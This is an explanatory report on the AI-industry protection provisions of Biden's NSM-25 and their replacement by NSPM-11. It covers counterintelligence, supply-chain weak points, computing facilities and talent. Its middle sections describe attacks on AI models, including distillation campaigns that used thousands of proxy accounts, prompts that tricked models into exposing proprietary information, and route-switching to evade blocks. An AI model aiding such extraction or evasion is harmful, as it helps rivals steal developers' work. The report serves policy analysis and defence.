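# NSM-25's provisions on protecting US AI developers, chips and AI talent

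## What was NSM-25, and what became of it?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Most of it concerned the government's own use of AI, but subsections 3.1 and 3.2 dealt with the American companies and researchers who build the technology. In them, Biden ordered federal agencies to guard AI developers against foreign spying, find weak points in the AI supply chain, support chips and computing facilities, and bring foreign AI experts into the country. President Donald Trump rescinded the whole memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11).

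### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is an instruction from the president to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Presidents have issued such directives since the National Security Act of 1947. According to *Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024), a law review study of the practice, these directives usually notify agency heads of a decision and require some follow-up. They can cover subjects outside defence in the narrow sense. In May 1986, President Reagan used one to have the Departments of Defense and Commerce encourage the domestic machine tool industry to improve its production base, so Biden had a precedent for using such a directive to help an industry.

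A memorandum binds only executive branch officials. Zach Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that NSM-25's safety-testing provisions put no mandatory duties on companies. Subsections 3.1 and 3.2 don't either, since every order in them goes to an agency, a White House office or an interagency committee. Companies could still be affected indirectly, for example when a committee reviewing foreign investments used its existing legal powers to examine a deal more closely.

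Biden also provided no money. Section 8 required agencies to carry out the memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with whatever funds Congress gave them, and created no rights that private parties could enforce in court. Biden told the White House Chief of Staff's office only to "coordinate" efforts on permits for data centres. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from a Washington think tank, reads that verb as a tacit admission that much of the authority over budgets and regulation lies with Congress and with state and local governments.

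Presidential directives with continuing effect stay in force when the presidency changes hands, but the new president can generally amend, repeal or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Shaw adds that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum, without publishing anything. NSM-25 formally remained in force after January 2025, but this is therefore weak evidence that agencies were still acting on it.

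### Why Biden issued it

NSM-25 originated in Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of 30 October 2023. Subsection 4.8 (Federal Register, 2023) gave two senior White House officials 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to submit a proposed national security memorandum. The memorandum had to provide guidance for defence and intelligence agencies on adopting AI, including safeguards for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and to direct continued action against adversaries' use of AI. Neither requirement mentions AI companies, chips or immigration, but the drafters could address them under a broader instruction in the same subsection to outline actions on the "national security risks and potential benefits posed by AI".

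In section 1 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden described a shift in the AI field "that has occurred mostly outside of Government". Private companies held much of the computing power and expertise behind it. *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a similar point when he launched the memorandum at the National Defense University. Sullivan recalled the government's early and critical role in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, then said that "the private sector has propelled much of the last decade of progress" in AI.

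A state that builds its own weapons can guard its own laboratories, but NSM-25 was mainly concerned with frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, and companies held those. The industry also depended heavily on scientists and engineers who had moved to the United States. On this reasoning, a theft from a private company, a shortage of computing power or a slow visa could weaken national security even if no government system was involved. In subsection 3.1, Biden also warned that rival states might soon spend sums on research that American developers could not match without supportive government policy.

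### The place of subsections 3.1 and 3.2

Biden set three objectives in NSM-25: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to put powerful AI to work for national security, and to build international rules for it. Section 3 served the first objective. Subsection 3.1 was about promoting the industry, subsection 3.2 was about protecting it from foreign intelligence services, and subsection 3.3 set up voluntary safety testing under the Department of Commerce's AI Safety Institute. Section 4 covered the government's own use of AI, with a companion document that listed prohibited and high-impact uses, and section 5 covered diplomacy. Shaw counts more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies in the whole memorandum, of which subsections 3.1 and 3.2 contained twelve. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held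 the day before publication, a senior official emphasized the government's commitments about its own use of AI rather than these two subsections.

NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which remains secret. The public text describes its subject as sensitive national security issues, including ways to counter adversaries' use of AI, and an official on the White House call told reporters that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". That matches the requirement in Executive Order 14110 for action against adversaries, so the annex probably contains much of the response to that requirement. The annex also contained orders, since Section 6 of the White House text required several agencies to report what they had done about their taskings, expressly including those in the annex. The public text may therefore omit some of the government's measures against foreign spying.

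### The twelve taskings

A tasking is an order in a presidential memorandum for a named agency to take a specific action, sometimes by a deadline. The table lists all twelve taskings in the operative paragraphs of subsections 3.1 and 3.2. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, and CFIUS is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks.

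| Paragraph | Who had to act | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1(c)(i) | Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security | Use all available legal powers to attract experts in AI and related fields | Ongoing |
| 3.1(c)(ii) | Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | Analyse the AI talent market at home and abroad | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.1(c)(iii) | Director of the National Economic Council | Coordinate an assessment of the private AI sector's competitive advantage and recommend policies | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
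| 3.1(c)(iv) | National security adviser | Convene agencies to explore faster visa processing for people working with sensitive technologies | 90 days (22 January 2025) |
| 3.1(e)(i) | Departments of Defense and Energy, intelligence agencies | Consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities | None |
| 3.1(e)(ii) | National Science Foundation | Share computing power and data with researchers who lack them | Ongoing |
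| 3.1(e)(iii) | Department of Energy | Launch a pilot project on federated (linked but separate) AI and data sources | 180 days (22 April 2025) |
| 3.1(e)(iv) | Office of the White House Chief of Staff, with the Department of Energy and others | Coordinate faster permits and incentives for AI infrastructure | None |
| 3.1(e)(v) | Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, intelligence agencies | Invest in strategic AI technologies and encourage private investment | None |
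| 3.2(b)(i) | National Security Council staff and ODNI | Review intelligence priorities and recommend changes to improve detection of threats to US AI | 90 days (22 January 2025) |
| 3.2(b)(ii) | ODNI, with other agencies | Identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain, list likely ways to disrupt them, and reduce the risks | 180 days (22 April 2025), then ongoing |
| 3.2(d)(i) | CFIUS | Consider whether a deal would give foreign actors access to proprietary AI knowledge | None |

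Biden left office on 20 January 2025, two days before the two 90-day deadlines and about three months before the four 180-day deadlines. The day after publication, McKenzie noted that most of the memorandum's deadlines fell after Biden's term, which left much of the work to the next administration's discretion. The earliest deadlines, at 30 and 45 days, fell within his term, but they were for setting up a working group on procurement and a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers.

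Four of the six dated taskings went wholly or partly to the president's staff and economic advisers, whose leadership changes with the president, so these taskings were easy to drop. Agencies can finish early, though, and in January 2025 Shaw thought the White House would probably complete the recommendations on intelligence priorities before the inauguration.

The six tasks with deadlines were the more modest ones. Five called for a review, an analysis, a list or a meeting, and the sixth for a pilot project. The orders to make practical changes, such as bringing in experts, speeding up permits or investing in technology, had no deadlines. Under Section 6, the main agencies had to report to the president on their work within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, and then every year for at least five years. Biden did not require these reports to be published.

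### From revocation to replacement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), told senior officials to end all the measures the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI models. NSM-25 remained in force after both actions. Biden had issued it to fulfil Executive Order 14110, but it was a separate directive and did not lapse with the order. In *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a Just Security podcast episode recorded after the revocation, the host listed the memorandum among the pieces of Biden's AI policy "still in place".

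NSM-25 was in force for a little over nineteen months, more than sixteen of them under Trump. On 5 June 2026, section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it, along with "associated guidance".

The new memorandum mainly covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies acquire and control AI. Trump organised it under four headings. Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay, and adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source systems to government needs. Under assurance, agencies must make sure that systems are reliable and that no company can disable or materially alter them without the government's knowledge and approval. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use. Trump also ordered a new classified annex within 90 days, by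 3 September 2026.

Helping the wider AI industry is a much smaller part of Trump's NSPM-11 than it was of NSM-25. The lists of addressees reflect this change. Biden sent NSM-25 to officials including the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of the National Science Foundation and the president's two chief economic advisers, none of whom is on Trump's list. NSPM-11 still provides some protection for developers by ordering agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies.

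The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which called NSM-25 outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Both complaints concern the government's use of AI, not NSM-25's orders on spying, supply chains or visas. The complaint about vendors is hard to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, in which Biden asked for procurement changes that would let more companies compete and give the government access to a wide range of systems.

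A recent dispute explains that charge better. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* centred its account of NSPM-11 on that dispute.

Outside readers disagreed about how much NSPM-11 had changed, largely because they compared it with different policies. Compared with Biden's safeguards, it looked like a sharp break. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed Trump's references to constitutional rights and privacy law as lip service.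 Klare compared the memorandum with Trump's own hands-off policy of 2025 and found a "more cautious, custodial stance".

Former officials tended to see less of a break. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz gave separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who had worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" in the policy for national security agencies, but doubted whether this White House would honour the language on accountability. Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, started from the fact that national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, which had also motivated Biden's drafters. Biden had responded by trying to strengthen and protect the owners. In Nguyen's account, Trump's answer combines security partnerships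 with contract terms that stop a supplier from switching a system off.

In January 2025, Shaw predicted that Trump would probably drop the provisions on bias, keep or extend those on foreign threats, and continue most of the work on infrastructure. Shaw was uncertain about the immigration provisions, and allowed that the administration might find it easier to repeal the whole document and replace parts as needed, which is what happened. The forecast was fairly accurate about subjects. NSPM-11 has orders on protecting AI companies' technology and on computing facilities for the government's own use, and nothing on visas. The forecast was less accurate about particular orders. Shaw expected Trump to build on the supply-chain review and the closer screening of foreign investment if he did not repeal the memorandum outright, and NSPM-11 has no direct counterpart to either.

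## How was the government to protect AI developers from foreign spying?

In subsection 3.2 of NSM-25, Biden judged that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain the results of American AI work and use them for their own national security. He listed four methods that rival states had used to collect American scientific knowledge: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. The first three don't require breaking into a computer system, because a research partner, shareholder or employee with legitimate access passes on what they learn.

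Biden also warned of "gray-zone methods", in which a foreign government uses its own laws to get technology, and gave two examples. A technology transfer requirement makes a company share its technology, often with a local partner, before it can do business in a country. A data localisation requirement makes a company keep data on servers inside the country, where the authorities can reach it more easily. The company is obeying the law in both cases, so a security team looking for intruders would find nothing wrong.

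### What a thief would gain

NSM-25 called the most valuable targets "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model much cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use. The main example is model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Producing them takes huge amounts of data and thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can use the model without paying for the training, although they still need chips to run it. They can also train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, for example to remove the developer's safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen models to its own ends.

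Biden's definition could also cover the training data and code behind a model. Newer models may overtake a stolen one within months, but knowledge of how to train models can stay useful for longer because it also helps a rival build the next one.

### What Biden told agencies to do

The staff of the National Security Council and ODNI had 90 days to review two documents that set priorities for the intelligence agencies. In the President's Intelligence Priorities, the president sets out the subjects that matter most. ODNI turns these into the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks topics by importance for particular countries and groups. Agencies use the rankings to decide what intelligence to collect and where to assign analysts. Biden wanted changes that would make agencies better at spotting foreign intelligence threats to AI developers and related industries such as chip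 design.

If an agency intercepts a foreign spy service's messages, a higher ranking could lead it to search them for plans against American AI laboratories. The agency might then learn of an operation before the laboratory did, but this would only help if someone warned the laboratory. Biden declared it government policy to protect the AI intellectual property of companies, civil society and universities and, "as necessary, to provide appropriate Government assistance". He didn't say which agency should help, when, or how.

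Biden was more specific about published advice. In paragraph 3.3(h)(ii), in the subsection on AI safety, he told the Department of Defense, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to publish unclassified guidance, "where appropriate", on known threats to AI systems and ways to prevent and detect them. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI joined allied agencies in publishing such guidance, on securing the data that developers use to train and run AI. They might well have done so without NSM-25, since they had issued similar advice before it. Published guidance reaches small developers whose staff have no security clearances, but foreign spies can read it too, so agencies have to leave out anything that would reveal how they know about a threat.

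Lastly, CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, was to consider "as appropriate" whether a deal would give foreign actors access to proprietary information on AI training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances or critical technical artifacts.

This matters most for minority investments. Under a 2018 law, CFIUS can review some stakes that give the investor no control if the American company works with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must also give the investor a seat or observer on the board, a role in important decisions, or access to nonpublic technical information.

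Suppose a foreign fund offers to buy 4% of an American AI developer that meets these conditions. The fund could not outvote the other shareholders, but the contract gives it an observer at board meetings and a briefing from the research staff every three months. The observer would learn which training methods had worked, which had failed, and how much computing power each saved. If the fund's home government could demand this information, the investment would give that government much of what it might otherwise need a spy to collect. CFIUS could approve the deal, negotiate conditions such as removing the observer and the briefings, or refer the deal to the president, who can block it.

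NSM-25 specified which kinds of AI knowledge the committee should look for, but gave it no new powers. Biden had already told the committee, in Executive Order 14083 of September 2022, to consider how foreign investments might affect American leadership in AI. The committee still could not have reviewed a small, passive stake with no special access.

### Stronger promises than orders

Officials described some of these measures more firmly than the public text supports. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) said that NSM-25 made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against American AI "a top-tier intelligence priority". It also said that the memorandum directed agencies to give developers timely information on cybersecurity and counterintelligence (detecting and stopping spying, theft and sabotage by foreign intelligence services). Sullivan made both points in his speech launching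 the memorandum, and added that the new priority would bring "more resources and more personnel".

In the public text, Biden ordered only a review of intelligence priorities, followed by recommendations. He promised developers "appropriate" assistance but did not mention timely warnings. The classified annex may contain firmer orders, since the government keeps most of its intelligence priorities secret. Or officials may have been describing the result they expected from the review.

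The difference mattered once Biden left office, because the new administration could ignore the review's recommendations. If developers received no warnings, they had no public order to cite.

### Proven theft and alleged copying

The best-documented theft took place before Biden signed NSM-25 and involved an insider, Google software engineer Linwei Ding. According to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's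 technology.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge upheld the trade secret convictions but acquitted Ding of espionage, because evidence of an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft did not prove deliberate collusion with the Chinese government.

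Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to one of its Chinese investors. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The theft conviction stands unless the appeal succeeds, but prosecutors failed to prove that the theft was espionage for a foreign state.

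The accusations about distillation involve far more activity but have weaker legal support. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. Developers routinely do this legitimately, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. It becomes a distillation attack when someone copies a model's abilities without permission by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The copier never sees the weights and does not need a spy, an investment or a break-in. Subsection 3.2 of NSM-25 did not mention distillation.

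Three American developers reported such attacks in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had disguised their location to collect ChatGPT's answers. On the same day, according to Fox News, Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models. Anthropic claimed, according to Just Security, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like it belonged to a busy customer.

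White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo of 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts that tricked models into exposing proprietary information. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

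On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies allegedly hid their traffic by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details, and by switching automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies believed this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six responded to requests for comment.

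These charges are plausible, since three competing developers and three agencies described similar behaviour. But the developers have a commercial interest in the charges, which have not been tested at trial as the case against Ding was. It is also unclear how far the law treats distillation as theft. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies had violated developers' terms of use, which is a matter of contract. CyberScoop notes that American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of illegally training on copyrighted work.

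### Could laboratories keep out a determined state?

Security specialists most fear that a foreign intelligence service will copy the weights of a leading American model. No such theft is publicly known. Ding's documents concerned Google's AI supercomputing technology, and distillation copies only a model's behaviour.

Outside experts are pessimistic about whether companies could prevent foreign spying. CSET considers the most advanced American models "currently vulnerable to theft" by the Chinese Communist Party. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) compared laboratories working towards very advanced AI to private nuclear facilities, and argued that commercial companies cannot defend themselves alone against a state's intelligence services. Outsiders have little hard evidence to check these judgements against because companies keep the details of their defences private.

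The judgements are worth taking seriously because a spy service can spend years on a single target, combine hacking with recruited insiders, and accept losses that would ruin a criminal gang. A company also has to let many of its researchers work with the models it is trying to protect. Government help could be particularly useful because intelligence agencies may know which employees or suppliers a foreign service is trying to recruit or compromise.

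### Trump's security partnerships

Trump dealt with this problem more directly in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. He gave the Department of War (his name for the Department of Defense), the Department of Energy, ODNI and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships were to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks".

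Trump listed several kinds of help that the partnerships might include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly experts attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to the companies that supply the armed forces.

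Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that data centres have become more attractive targets during international tension. Agencies could vet staff against intelligence that private employers never see.

Trump's NSPM-11 gave a firmer order to assist companies than Biden's public one, because it named the responsible agencies and set a deadline. The agencies had to form partnerships, but they could choose what to offer, and companies could refuse. On intelligence collection, Biden wanted agencies to look for foreign operations against American developers, whereas Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 gives priority to foreign countries' own AI technologies, uses and policies where they threaten the United States. An agency could follow that order without looking for spies inside American laboratories, although the new classified annex may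 cover them.

It is unclear whether the partnerships existed by 3 October. Agencies might not announce them, since intelligence sharing and staff vetting usually happen in private. The September advisory is the clearest public example of the kind of help that section 4(c) describes. In it, agencies advised developers to detect suspicious use, change how their models respond to it, and share intelligence with one another. But the FBI and CISA, which helped write the advisory, are not among the agencies that section 4(c) put in charge, and press accounts do not connect the advisory to NSPM-11.

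On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. It was to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. CISA had no visible role in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The force may help agencies that had been approaching the same companies separately, but its creation does not show that the section 4(c) partnerships were working.

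### Objections to the partnerships

Some critics think voluntary help is too weak. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argued on 30 November that Washington must treat laboratory security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to companies as a business decision. There is a good economic argument for this view. A developer bears the whole burden of strong security, including slower research, but the country suffers much of the damage if a rival state steals the model. A company acting in its own interest may therefore spend too little on security, and even the most careless company can refuse the government's help.

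Compulsory standards also have drawbacks. RAND, a policy research organisation that studied seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, warns that very strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has also argued against overregulation and for closer work with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). In any case, Trump could not have imposed general security duties on private companies through a memorandum.

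Voluntary partnerships are probably better suited to countering distillation than the theft of model weights. Developers lose business when competitors distil their models, so they have good reason to share information about it, and several have already done so publicly. They have less reason to accept expensive protections against a theft that may never happen. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the NSA offer AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights the same threat detection it already provides to industry. Participation would be voluntary and might reduce the cost of protection.

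Help with vetting could also lead to unfair treatment of foreign-born employees. In section 4(c), Trump did not say whom agencies could check, what information they could use, or whether an employee could challenge the result. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics accused it of treating researchers of Chinese origin as suspects. If AI companies treated foreign birth as a warning sign, they could drive away workers the industry depends on, even if few of them were spies.

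The reply is that insiders do steal, as Ding did, and that companies cannot check for links to foreign intelligence services on their own. Agencies and companies could reduce the risk of discrimination by basing checks on access, so that everyone able to copy model weights goes through the same vetting, wherever they were born. That would be a sensible safeguard, but section 4(c) does not require it. NSPM-11 prohibits developing or using AI for unlawful surveillance, but ordinary background checks can be done without AI.

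Others worry that the partnerships could bring the state and the largest companies too close together. Agencies may find it easiest to share secrets with companies that already have cleared staff and government contracts. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 to use eight leading AI companies' systems on its classified networks. Those companies would start with an advantage over a small developer or a university. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made a similar complaint about the government's unpublished rules for reviewing new models, which open-source developers had mostly not seen.

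A company that sells to the government may also find it hard to refuse a security partnership. The law firm Crowell & Moring raised a similar concern about another part of NSPM-11, a planned reserve of outside AI experts, asking whether taking part might become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The same could happen with security partnerships, particularly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed what a supplier risks by resisting the government's terms. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a wider shift in control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

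Publishing more would partly answer this objection, since any developer could read the September advisory and act on it without a contract or a security clearance. The Next Web, however, criticised the agencies' suggestion that developers secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, because an innocent customer could receive worse answers and never know. Agencies also cannot publish warnings about a particular employee or an ongoing hacking operation, so the government would still have to give some of the most useful help privately to the companies it chose to work with.

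## How were chips, supply chains and computing power to be secured?

Paragraph 3.2(b)(ii) of NSM-25 gave ODNI 180 days to identify "critical nodes in the AI supply chain", meaning companies, plants, materials or services whose loss or compromise would be hard to remedy. ODNI also had to list the most plausible ways in which foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A blockade could disrupt a chip factory by stopping its output, while a spy could compromise it by hiding a flaw in its chips. The Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security had to help ODNI with the list and then keep reducing the risks on it.

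Biden limited the list to threats from foreign actors, so ODNI did not strictly have to consider an earthquake in Taiwan, though one could do as much damage as sabotage.

### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, chips built to do the enormous number of calculations that AI models need, show how ODNI's method might work. Nvidia's engineers design the circuits. A factory builds up the processor layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using a lithography machine that prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Other factories stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and a data centre runs thousands of these units together.

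The table gives a leading supplier and one possible attack for each step. The accelerator share comes from MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's research note. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) covers companies that make chips for others, and its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers memory. The packaging figure, from Zeng (2026) in *Foundry 2.0*, is a capacity target, not a market share. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates who owns the world's AI computing power.

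| Step | Leading supplier | Position | A plausible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Over 80% of AI accelerators, early 2026 | Hackers alter design files before production |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Saboteurs damage a plant that makes an irreplaceable part |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% of contract chipmaking, third quarter of 2026 | China blockades Taiwan |
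| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea) | 50%, second quarter of 2026 | A government restricts exports of a vital chemical, as Japan did to South Korea in 2019 |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Target of 125,000 wafers a month | Malware stops factory machines, as a virus did by accident at TSMC in 2018 |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (US) | 71% of AI computing power between them, end of 2025 | Attackers cut the power supply |

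TSMC's 75% covers older kinds of chip as well as advanced ones. Zeng expects TSMC to have only 44% of a broader market in 2026 that also includes firms making chips of their own design. SK hynix may already have lost its lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein based the estimate on South Korean export statistics, not company accounts.

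Market share is only a first guide to which nodes are critical, so ODNI would also have had to ask how quickly the damage from a disruption would spread and how long a replacement would take. If ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had until they ran short of parts. If TSMC's Taiwanese plants stopped, the supply of new accelerators would run out within months, and a new factory takes years to build. Losing one data centre would hurt its owner, but the rest of the industry would keep running.

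Memory makers also have little spare capacity. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix expects the global shortage to last through 2030 and that long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If an attack stopped one memory maker, its customers could not simply buy from the other two.

Foreign companies lead four of the six steps, so American agencies could not fix the worst weaknesses alone. They would have needed the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to guard plants or share warnings. Yet Biden did not name the State Department among the agencies responsible for this task, although its intelligence bureau could have taken part as a member of the intelligence community.

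No list of critical nodes has become public, and it isn't known whether ODNI finished one. Secrecy would make sense, because a ranked list of weak points would also help a saboteur choose targets.

Trump has since given intelligence agencies a similar but vaguer job. Nextgov's *Trump’s national security strategy wants spy agencies to watch world supply chains* (2025) quotes his December 2025 strategy as saying they "will monitor key supply chains and technological advances around the world". In August 2026 the White House also published a list of 15 critical technology areas, including AI and autonomy, which has 12 subfields, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). Researchers can use the list to see which technologies matter, but it doesn't identify the factories or suppliers whose loss would hurt the country most.

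Trump's NSPM-11 sets the goal of a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict" but contains no order to find the weak points. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that setbacks at CISA and at the national database of software flaws have left the government less able to address risks to the AI supply chain.

### The five orders on computing power

In paragraph 3.1(d), Biden said the United States had to keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced AI computing facilities. The five tasks assigned in paragraph 3.1(e) dealt mainly with the facilities.

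The Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies had to "consider" large-scale AI whenever they planned, built or renovated computing facilities, but they could decide against providing for it. Where appropriate, they were to make the facilities capable of running frontier AI for science and intelligence analysis.

The Energy Department has since gone well beyond that. In October 2025 it announced a supercomputer called Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It has also offered its land to private developers. ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025) reported that Trump wanted a first site for an AI data centre on department land within 90 days. In July 2025 the department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. These projects serve the purpose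 Biden described, but Trump's officials presented them as his policy, not as work under NSM-25.

The National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, data or software that federal agencies and companies contribute. Biden ordered the foundation to keep using the pilot to help universities, nonprofits and independent researchers who could not afford such resources. The pilot continued under Trump, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported a lasting version. Later that year, the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre.

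**The federated AI pilot.** The Energy Department had until 22 April 2025 to launch a pilot project testing federated AI and data sources for training and running frontier models. In a federated system, computers and data stay at separate sites but work on one task. For example, three laboratories that cannot pool their data can each train a copy of a model on their own data, send only the changes in the model to the others, and repeat the process with the combined result. Sending large updates back and forth can slow the training, and the pilot was meant to measure such losses.

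The department does not appear to have announced a pilot under this order. The nearest successor is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. In section 4(d) of NSPM-11, he told the department to use it for national security work too.

NSM-25 required the White House Chief of Staff's office to coordinate quicker approvals and incentives for data centres, power plants, transmission lines and fibre cables. Biden and then Trump issued executive orders to follow this up.

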